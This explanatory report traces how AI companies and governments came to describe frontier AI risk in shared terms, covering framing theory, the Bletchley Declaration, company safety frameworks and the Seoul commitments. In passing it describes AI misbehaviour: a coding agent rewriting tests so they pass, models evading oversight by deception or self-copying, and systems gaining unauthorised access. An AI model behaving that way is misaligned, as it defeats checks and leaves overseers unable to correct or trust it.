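# How frontier AI developers and governments came to describe AI risk in the same terms

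## What a risk framing is and how to tell when one is shared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023, these companies have published policies on the severe risks of their own models, governments have passed laws and signed declarations about the same models, and both have met at a series of international summits. The resulting documents often describe the danger in similar ways. Terms such as "frontier models", "independent evaluation" and "capability thresholds" appear in company policies and in statements by heads of government, usually alongside a short list of harms: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and AI systems that people can no longer control.

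It is harder to tell whether this amounts to agreement, because a government and a company can use the same phrase for quite different plans. They can also arrive at the same phrase without either copying the other.

### Framing

A risk framing describes a danger by selecting which harms count, what causes them, who is responsible and what should be done. The idea comes from communication research, where, as de Vreese and Lecheler note in *Framing Theory*, scholars have never settled on a single definition. The most practical definition for comparing policy texts comes from the American communication scholar Robert Entman (1993). In *Framing*, he says that to frame is to select some aspects of a situation and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Frames have four functions: they define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy.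 In Entman's example, American foreign news during the cold war presented civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the judgement and US support for the other side as the remedy. A text may perform only some of these functions. With this scheme, a reader can go through a declaration sentence by sentence and mark which function, if any, each sentence performs.

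An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows how much a frame can matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Seventy-two percent chose the certain option, but only 22 percent chose it when the psychologists described it as one under which 400 people would die. Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced anybody. Frames also exist in the minds of writers and readers and in the wider culture, and a declaration is direct evidence only of what its drafters wrote.

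In an invented case, a person with no training in biology asks a chatbot about a dangerous pathogen and gets advice good enough to act on. Here are four ways to describe it.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Someone wants to do harm with a general tool | The user's intent | The user is to blame | Refusals, account checks, prosecution |
| Product defect | A product on the market gives dangerous output | Poor choices in training and testing | The developer failed in its duty of care | Recall, repair, liability |
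| National security threat | Hostile groups gain a weapons capability | The spread of a strategic technology | The state must prevent it | Classified testing, controls on access and export |
| Failure of public health | The population is open to an outbreak | Weak disease surveillance and thin vaccine stocks | Governments neglected their preparations | Surveillance, vaccines, hospital capacity |

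None of these descriptions is false, but they assign responsibility to different people, and each leaves something out. In Entman's view, what a frame omits can guide an audience as strongly as what it includes. A writer who treats the case as misuse has little reason to ask why the developer sold a model that could answer the question. A lawyer arguing product defect can largely ignore what the user intended. If the case is treated as a matter of national security, officials will probably keep the test results secret, so outsiders can't check them. A public health description hardly needs to mention the chatbot, since hospitals face the same outbreak wherever the pathogen came from. Marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, is central if the complaint is that AI has made an attack easier, but nearly irrelevant if the complaint is that vaccine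 stocks are low.

### The basic risk terms

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a programmer tells a coding agent to make some software pass its tests, and the agent rewrites the tests. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The agent that rewrote the tests is misaligned but still easy to switch off, so misalignment does not always involve loss of control, though writers often conflate the two. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons and threats.

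These terms name different kinds of things, so they can overlap. Misuse and misalignment are causes of harm, loss of control is a state of affairs, and CBRN is a class of weapon. The chatbot case, for example, falls under both misuse and CBRN. A list such as "CBRN, cyber, loss of control" mixes these kinds, and the same incident can fall under different categories in two lists that look alike.

### Three levels of agreement

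Two texts can share wording, categories of risk, or thresholds and consequences. Shared wording is the easiest to find, because a reader can search for a term such as "frontier AI". Texts share categories when they cover the same dangers, even under different names. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a policy requires further tests, safeguards or a halt. Sharing thresholds and consequences is the most demanding standard, because the same model with the same test results would have to trigger the same duty under both texts.

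Suppose a company policy and a national law are both meant to manage "severe CBRN risk from frontier models". Under the policy, the company promises not to release any model that could give real help to a person without scientific training. The law applies only to models that could help an expert team design a new pathogen, and it requires the developer to notify a ministry within thirty days. The two documents use the same words for the same category of risk, but the policy would stop the company from releasing a chatbot that could help the novice but not the expert team, while the law would let the company sell it without notifying the ministry.

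In September 2026, twenty-two political leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They pointed to AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, and they asked for mandatory testing before deployment. Later that month, six US companies signed an accord with the White House that reflects a similar worry. Its internal controls are meant to stop models from entering digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Under the accord, the checking is done by an internal team, an external auditor hired by the company, and a committee of the company's own board. The leaders also wanted states to convene when AI systems cross certain thresholds, but they named none, as Hindustan Times pointed out in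 *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), so there are no thresholds yet to agree or disagree with.

Entman had noticed the same layering in the debate before the Gulf War. American elites shared one account of the problem, its cause and its wrongness, and argued over whether to fight at once or give sanctions more time. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait was outside the debate, so its supporters had little chance of affecting policy. A shared account of a danger can narrow the remedies people consider, even while they argue over the ones that remain.

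### Why descriptions might converge

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the spread of a policy or its wording from one body to another. It can happen through copying, learning, pressure or shared advisers. Shared descriptions of AI risk have four candidate causes, and more than one may have shaped the same text.

The simplest explanation for a shared framing is common evidence. Companies and ministries read the same test results and incident reports, so they can describe a risk in the same terms without copying each other.

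Developers and governments also share experts. A fairly small group of researchers advise developers, sit on government panels and write the background papers, and they take their vocabulary with them. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a February 2025 policy memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, gives some idea of how connected these researchers are. Its thirty authors include two at Google DeepMind, alongside others at Oxford, Tsinghua University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the Carnegie Endowment.

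Critics tend to attribute shared terms to company influence. Developers have the models, the test data and many of the people who understand both, and officials who depend on them may adopt their terms. The strong form of this influence is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the policy meant to govern it towards its own interests. Developers would plausibly prefer a framing that emphasises malicious users over one that emphasises defective products, but a plausible motive is not evidence that they influenced officials.

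State interest means that governments adopt a framing because it serves them. The framing can justify control over a strategic technology or bring prestige. After the first summit, a minister told the UK Parliament that the event had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety".

### What documents can prove

Dates can rule out a source, since a declaration of 2023 cannot have borrowed from a report of 2025, but they cannot show that a text borrowed from an earlier one. Citations are better evidence. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a text from governments and companies, lists the work it builds on, including the company commitments from the Seoul summit and the Call for Control. Its drafters therefore knew those texts and wanted readers to see the connection, though the list does not show which phrase came from which text.

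Joint authorship proves that the coauthors were in contact. Velasco and colleagues, a group that included Google DeepMind staff, recommended in a memo that leading AI companies have a place in the summits' core discussions. This does not prove that Google DeepMind sought the recommendation, and the memo includes a note that authorship does not imply agreement with every proposal.

Successive drafts are the best evidence of how a phrase entered a government text. If the phrase is missing from a ministry's first draft, appears in a company's written comments and is then in the final version, there is little doubt that it came from the company. Such records often exist for legislation but seldom for diplomatic texts.

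Everything else, such as a shared phrase, two drafters at the same meeting, or an official who used to work for a developer, is suggestive at most. Even identical wording can mislead. On 10 November 2026 the Dutch foreign ministry published the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which opens with the same paragraphs as the Paris Call of the day before. It is the French text under another title, so counting matching phrases across the two would mean comparing a document with itself.

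Lists of supporters need similar care, because signing a text and helping to write it support different conclusions about influence. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the AI companies signatories to the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 and credits the drafting to the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences. *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (Khaleej Times, 2026) says the guidelines were "developed with" the companies.

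### Where the drafters meet

The best-known forum is the series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next one in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 followed. Geneva will host the 2027 summit on 21 and 22 June, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

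The summit series has no treaty or charter. According to Velasco and colleagues' account of its first years, hosts were chosen ad hoc, each had wide freedom to shape the agenda, and there was no permanent secretariat. They argue that this looseness helped win the commitment of heads of government but also made results uneven from one summit to the next.

The organisers of the Bletchley summit planned on about 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society, according to the British technology news site UKTN in *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). UKTN later counted 40 industry and related organisations on the official list, 20 of them with headquarters in the United States, in *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). The academic and civil society groups on that list, which the UK Government published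 as *AI Safety Summit* (2023), include the Algorithmic Justice League and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Velasco, in *The AI Summit Series*, argues that this mixture of guests sets the summits apart from the G7 and G20, and that a meeting of states alone could not have produced the companies' Seoul commitments.

Guests at the UK's AI Safety Summit may well have shared a vocabulary before they arrived, which makes it harder to credit the summits with creating a common language. In its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK Government promised to invite people "who have already done thinking in this area".

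AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. Governments announced the first ones just before the Bletchley summit. By early 2025, institutes from nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, belonged to a network with the European Union's AI Office. China was not a member. Several institutes have since changed their names, and the British one is now the AI Security Institute. Developers also have their own consortia. The most important for this report is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023.

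The principal texts that came out of these companies, governments and meetings are, by date of publication or, for laws, of signature:

| Date | Text | Issued by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy, first version | Anthropic |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Governments at the Bletchley summit |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, first version | OpenAI |
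| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies at the Seoul summit |
| June 2024 | AI Act | European Union |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework, first version | Chinese standards committee |
| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first full edition | International group of scientists |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Governments at the Paris summit |
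| September 2025 | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | California |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act | New York |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Governments at the New Delhi summit |
| 21 September 2026 | A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Twenty-two political leaders |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | US administration and six companies |
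| 9 November 2026 | Paris Call for AI safety and security | Governments and companies |
| 4 December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | Ditchley Foundation, with AI companies |

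## The Bletchley Declaration and the term "frontier AI"

Researchers, companies and the American and British governments developed most of the Bletchley Declaration's vocabulary between May and October 2023, in texts they published within weeks of one another. One early British definition can be traced to its source by dates and wording alone.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to make the most severe dangers easier to talk about, and to show people who worried about them how many others did too. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Other signatories included professors at Tsinghua University and the Chinese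 Academy of Sciences, a member of the US Congress, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

In Entman's terms, the sentence defines a problem but gives no cause and barely suggests a remedy. A reader cannot tell whether a terrorist, a careless company or the AI system itself would cause the extinction, or who should prevent it. This vagueness probably made it easier for company heads and academics to sign the same text.

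Some people suspected that the warning was a marketing ploy, a question the Los Angeles Times raised in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). Others objected that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm already under way. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wanted governments and companies to deal with both kinds of risk, and he counted malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment among the immediate ones.

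That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament. The word "extinction" does not appear in the Bletchley Declaration, whose strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

### Where "frontier AI" came from

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, an advocate of responsible AI who took part in the summit, complained that the British government had let the AI industry set the agenda, and said that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". His remark prompted a search of news archives and academic databases. Making Science Public's blog post *Frontier AI* (2023) reports the results. The earliest uses it lists date from 2018, and quite a few come from Chinese news sources. In March 2018, for example, China Daily reported that the science minister, Wan Gang, wanted to train experts for "frontier AI-related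 science issues". The first academic articles to use the term, from 2019, are by Chinese researchers writing about medicine and finance. In these early texts "frontier" meant little more than "advanced".

So OpenAI did not coin the phrase. The idea that a frontier model is by definition a dangerous one is more recent, however, and here Stilgoe had a better case. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have "dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. They gave four examples of such capabilities:

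- letting a non-expert design and make a new biological or chemical weapon
- producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- mounting cyberattacks of unprecedented power
- evading human control through deception

Staff at AI developers helped write the definition, but they were a minority of the paper's 24 authors. Eight listed a post at a developer: four at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, one at Microsoft and one at Cohere's research lab. Another had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. According to a note on the first page, the authors' employers do not necessarily endorse the paper.

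It would also be odd to read the paper as industry lobbying. Anderljung and colleagues thought that companies were unlikely to regulate themselves well enough. They discussed compulsory registration, a supervisor with power to punish, and licences for releasing or even developing frontier models. They also conceded that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and acknowledged the risk of regulatory capture, since rules built on private expertise might be "biased towards pro-industry positions".

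Four days after the paper came out, three of its authors restated the definition on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, describing models with "dangerous capabilities that are sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Two months later, in September, the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce, which it had announced in April with £100 million, the Frontier AI Taskforce. A comparison in Making Science Public shows that the definition in the government's announcement of the new name matches the one on the Centre's website for twenty words in a row. A match that long on such a narrow subject is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The wording came from a research organisation's version of a paper that company staff had helped to write, but the two texts don't show who brought that wording into the ministry.

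### The White House commitments

Later in July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as the privacy group EPIC listed them in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The central promise was red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on purpose to find out what harm it can do. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies would give particular attention to five areas:

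- biological, chemical and radiological risks
- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting models to tools and physical systems
- the capacity of models to copy themselves
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

This list is similar to the short list used in later years, but it omits nuclear weapons. It includes both bias and weapons, so a company that kept its commitment would have tested for both in the same round.

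The promises about particular models applied only to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models that defined that frontier, so at the time of the announcement these promises didn't cover any model the companies were already selling.

The companies also agreed to create or join a body for shared safety standards, and the Frontier Model Forum followed within days. Its founders defined frontier models as those that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models", without mentioning danger. That same month, some of their employees had helped to define the frontier by the harm a model could do.

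The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations and promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct. The G7 produced such a code in October through its Hiroshima Process. The European University Institute's *Frontier AI, power and the public interest* groups that process with the British summit as initiatives whose promoters presented "frontier AI" as a historic turning point. The governments at Bletchley noted the relevance of cooperating on "common principles and codes of conduct", but accepted no obligation to follow a code.

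### The British discussion paper

By October the British government had a new definition. *Frontier AI*, its discussion paper for the summit, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed" the best models of the day. The Government Office for Science (2023) called this "the government's chosen definition". Officials had dropped the reference to danger from September, which brought the British wording closer to that of the White House and the Forum. This resemblance is weaker evidence of borrowing than the twenty words from September, because anyone who measures models against the best existing ones will use a similar phrase.

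The panel that reviewed the discussion paper included Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, and Sara Hooker of Cohere's lab, a coauthor of *Frontier AI Regulation*. The panel only commented on the draft, and the government stressed that the paper represented neither its own policy nor the panel's views.

On its web page for the paper, the UK government summed up the dangers as misuse, social harms and loss of control. The paper described catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk", in a passage that the forum post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”* reproduces. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, defended discussing such risks in public, arguing in the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* that the responsible course was to address people's fears "head on". The idea had reached the security services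 by October 2025. According to the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5 that month listed autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" among potential future threats, while stressing that he was not predicting a film plot.

### What the governments agreed

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, opens with the benefits of AI and its use in housing, jobs, schools, health care and the courts. The governments turn to risks in the third paragraph, starting with issues that are not specific to frontier AI. They list human rights, fairness, accountability, bias, privacy and data protection, as well as manipulated and deceptive content, and call all of these issues "critically important" and urgent.

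The Declaration then defines frontier AI as the discussion paper did, but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". A narrow model does one kind of task, such as designing molecules. The discussion paper had left narrow systems out, as had Anderljung and colleagues, who thought targeted laws would deal with them better.

The governments write that frontier models could cause harm through "potential intentional misuse" or "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They say this is partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes the models' abilities hard to predict. Anderljung and colleagues had made the same point in July, as the first of their three arguments for regulation. The governments are most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about disinformation, which frontier systems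 may amplify. They do not mention the chemical, radiological and nuclear parts of CBRN.

| Danger | Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | White House commitments, July 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | New weapons made by non-experts | Lower barriers to weapons | "Biotechnology", no weapons named |
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, with radiological risks | Not named |
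| Cyber | Catastrophic attacks | Finding and exploiting weaknesses | "Cybersecurity" |
| Loss of control | Evasion by deception | Models that copy themselves | "Issues of control" |
| Disinformation | Among the dangerous capabilities | Not on the red-teaming list | A risk that frontier AI may amplify |
| Bias and discrimination | Left to other policies | On the red-teaming list | In a separate paragraph |

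The categories are largely the same, but the wording gets vaguer as the number of parties rises. An engineer could design a test for whether a model copies itself. Designing one for "issues of control" would be much harder, but 28 governments could accept that phrase.

The governments say that developers of unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encourage them to be open about their plans for measuring and limiting dangerous capabilities. The governments themselves plan to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, and each plans to develop policies suited to those risks, though approaches "may differ based on national circumstances". They also resolve to support an international research network and to meet again in 2024. The Declaration contains no capability threshold and no duty to test a model or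 stop its release. In terms of the three levels set out earlier, the parties shared wording and categories but did not address thresholds or consequences.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union took part:

- **Africa:** Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- **The Americas:** Brazil, Canada, Chile and the United States
- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
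- **Europe:** France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- **The Middle East:** Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. People usually call the participating countries signatories, although the published text lists them as "countries represented". The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that the countries attending had agreed to the text and calls the result a "shared consensus".

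The group that discussed who should test the models the next day was much smaller than the group that had agreed on a description of the danger. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI. China, India, Brazil and all African states are missing from the list, but it doesn't show whether they declined or the hosts left them out.

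Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had already launched the world's first AI Safety Institute, which would do safety research as well as testing. They had also commissioned a report from Bengio on the state of the science.

### Testing the definitions

Texts from 2023 define a frontier model by how it compares with the best existing models, by the harm it could do, or by the amount of computation used to train it. Anderljung and colleagues raised the last of these as an option for regulators because, they acknowledged, their own definition was too imprecise for law. They gave the example of a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and estimated that a training run of this size would cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. Before training begins, a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use, but it may not learn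 what the model can do until afterwards.

Suppose a company released the world's best model a year ago and its rivals have since passed it. Customers still use the model, and it is as capable as it was at release.

Under a comparative definition, an older model that newer ones have surpassed is no longer frontier AI, even if it could still help someone make a weapon. Under a computation threshold it still counts, because the amount of computation used to train it does not change. But a fixed threshold can miss newer models, since better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that the threshold could fall over time. Under the danger definition, the older model counts for as long as it could do severe harm, and might stop counting if society's defences improved. This definition fits the purpose of regulation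 best, but somebody has to establish what the model can do, and in 2023 there was no rigorous way to do so before training.

As an example, the table shows whether GPT-4 counted as frontier AI in 2023 and whether it still did after better models appeared.

| Definition | GPT-4 in 2023 | GPT-4 after better models appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability (Anderljung and colleagues) | No: they saw no such danger in models then in use | No, unless new tests or further training revealed one |
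| More than 10^26 FLOP (an option in the same paper) | Probably not, to judge by cost | Probably not |
| More powerful than the current frontier (White House) | No: it helped to set the bar | No |
| Matches or exceeds today's best (Bletchley Declaration) | Yes | No, if "today" moves with the calendar |

The cost entry is based on the British discussion paper, which put the cost of developing the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds. GPT-4, one of the leading models of 2023, clearly meets only one of the four definitions.

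What counts as frontier AI depends on whether "today" in the last row means the day someone reads the Declaration or November 2023. On the first reading, the category is always a handful of new models. On the second, it permanently includes every model as good as GPT-4, and it grows each year until it takes in cheap, ordinary software. The first reading is surely the intended one, but the wording allows both.

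The forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* recommends "frontier AI" for the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that governance should not be limited to those models. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, notes that in practice writers often use "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI" interchangeably.

### The objections and the reply

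Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), published on Schneier on Security, argues that the American idea of open land for the taking served as "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation", and that it could do the same for AI companies. Gina Helfrich (a programme manager at the Centre for Technomoral Futures in Edinburgh, according to the Scottish AI Summit) used the subtitle of *The harms of terminology* (2024) to urge readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'". Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the same centre's research lead, had signed the extinction statement, so the term's critics and those warning of extinction were not entirely separate camps. The word is convenient for a company that wants to advertise its product as pioneering while warning that it is dangerous.

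A larger group of critics cared more about what the term left out. Stilgoe thought the risks on the summit's agenda were "mostly imaginary". An essay in Scientific American accused company labs of producing research that would "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Noel Sharkey, a professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, pointed out that researchers had shown systems already used in policing, courts, job interviews and airports to be inaccurate and prejudiced. He argued that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems".

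An airport face-matching system, one of Sharkey's examples, can harm thousands of people, but it is narrow and may be years old, so it does not count as frontier AI. The British government's definition therefore put most of Sharkey's concerns outside the summit's scope, regardless of how important anyone thought they were.

The government answered that a summit needs a subject. The discussion paper acknowledged other international efforts on AI and offered the summit as a place for "focused and deep discussion on AI safety at the frontier" that would complement them. Anderljung and colleagues had also presented frontier rules as one part of a wider set of policies, and called for urgent action on the risks of current systems. This is a reasonable defence of a two-day meeting, but a less convincing defence of where governments put their effort over several years, because it depends on somebody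 else dealing with the other risks. Researchers have since run experiments on whether talk of extreme risks makes people care less about present harms.

On the day before the summit, Stilgoe and others held a fringe event whose programme is a fair list of what they thought the summit lacked: climate impacts, justice, education, policing and borders, workers' rights, democracy, misinformation, creativity, privacy and surveillance. The Declaration mentions privacy, bias and deceptive content, and in it the governments recognise risks in education, employment and justice. It does not mention policing, borders, surveillance or creative work, and it mentions climate only as something that AI might help with. We cannot tell from the final text whether the drafters added these passages in response to critics or had planned them from the start.

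The critics gained the least on remedies. For bias and privacy, the governments said they "welcome relevant international efforts" in existing bodies, but for frontier AI they set an agenda, backed a research network and arranged to meet again the following year.

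## Company safety frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum and the Seoul commitments

At the Bletchley summit, governments encouraged developers to explain how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. One company, Anthropic, had already done so. It published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, six weeks before the summit, according to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. Companies give these policies many names, but all of them are frontier safety frameworks, meaning a developer's published rules for finding and limiting severe risks from its most capable models.

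The idea of a frontier safety policy may have come from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that it introduced the concept, though it published its primer on such policies a week after Anthropic's policy appeared. Eight months after Anthropic published its policy, the idea was included in an international text, the Seoul commitments.

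### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is the "if" in an if-then rule. If a model can do a particular dangerous thing, the developer must take particular precautions. The developer writes the rule before any model has reached the threshold, when no product launch depends on what the rule requires.

Most frameworks apply two tests in turn. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), calls the first an "enabling capability threshold". This test concerns the damage a model could do if the developer released it with no extra protection. If a model crosses the threshold, the developer must judge whether its safeguards are good enough for further training or release.

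The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold, called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them.

1. Testers run an uplift trial, which measures how much help the model gives. Some volunteers plan a task with the model and others plan it with ordinary tools.
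2. The volunteers who used the model do far better, and Anthropic concludes that the model has crossed the threshold.
3. A set of required safeguards now applies. These include measures against misuse by customers and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief with the weights could run the model without any of the company's controls.
4. Anthropic assesses whether the safeguards work. If they do, it can release the model.
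5. If they don't, Anthropic has to hold the model back. Until February 2026 it had also promised to pause development in such a case.

Another company could get the same test results and have no obligations under its own framework. The table covers a hypothetical model that gives science graduates substantial help with well-known chemical and radiological weapons, but none with biological ones. It applies the frameworks that METR excerpted in December 2025.

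| Framework | Help with a known chemical weapon | Help with a known radiological weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Crosses CBRN-3 | Crosses CBRN-3 |
| Microsoft | "High" risk | "High" risk |
| OpenAI | "High" capability | No threshold |
| Meta | Within its threat scenarios | Outside them |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | No threshold | No threshold |

All five companies would probably agree that they are guarding against weapons of mass destruction.

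### What companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung Electronics of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai of China.

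Each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits them to:

- assess the risks of a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable"
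- explain how safeguards will keep the risks below those thresholds
- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguards can do this
- report publicly on how they carry out these promises, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information

Anthropic's 2023 policy already had this structure of thresholds, safeguards and a halt. METR noted in the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) that three signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had detailed policies before the summit. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, welcomed the commitments as a step towards wider use of practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". The form of the Seoul text therefore probably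 came from company practice, though this evidence does not show who drafted it.

The Seoul commitments take their definition of frontier AI from the one governments used at Bletchley, but omit the word "today's" and the clause on narrow systems.

The companies decide what counts as an "intolerable" risk. They are supposed to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate". They should also explain how they chose the thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, but no government has to approve the thresholds. A company could decide that a risk becomes intolerable only when a model can build a weapon with no human help, sell models that fall just short of that, and still comply with the letter of its commitment.

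The signatories also kept the right to change their approach to any of the promises, including the promise to halt, as long as they publicly explained why.

The companies also did not list the "severe risks" they had in mind, and the commitments do not mention biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure or loss of control. This left room for a broader reading. In the same press release, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, praised the industry's growing attention to "the most pressing concerns", among which he included misinformation, data security and bias. Dan Hendrycks, then an adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as proof that the major companies "agree on basic safety standards". Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but thought that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it.

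According to a note in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), officials added more organisations on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit. Four of the twenty signatories in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* were not on the original list, namely 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and NVIDIA.

By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had published a framework for severe risks. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR found nothing from Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute or the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. (China has since developed frameworks of its own, which a later section covers.)

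### What the ministers agreed

The day after the companies' announcement, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The countries included Mexico and New Zealand but not Brazil, China or Ireland, which had taken part at Bletchley. The Chinese government did not join the statement, although a Chinese company had joined the companies' commitments.

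The ministers were more specific than the companies and named two capabilities that could pose severe risks. The first was being able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The second was the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying itself and adapting without permission.

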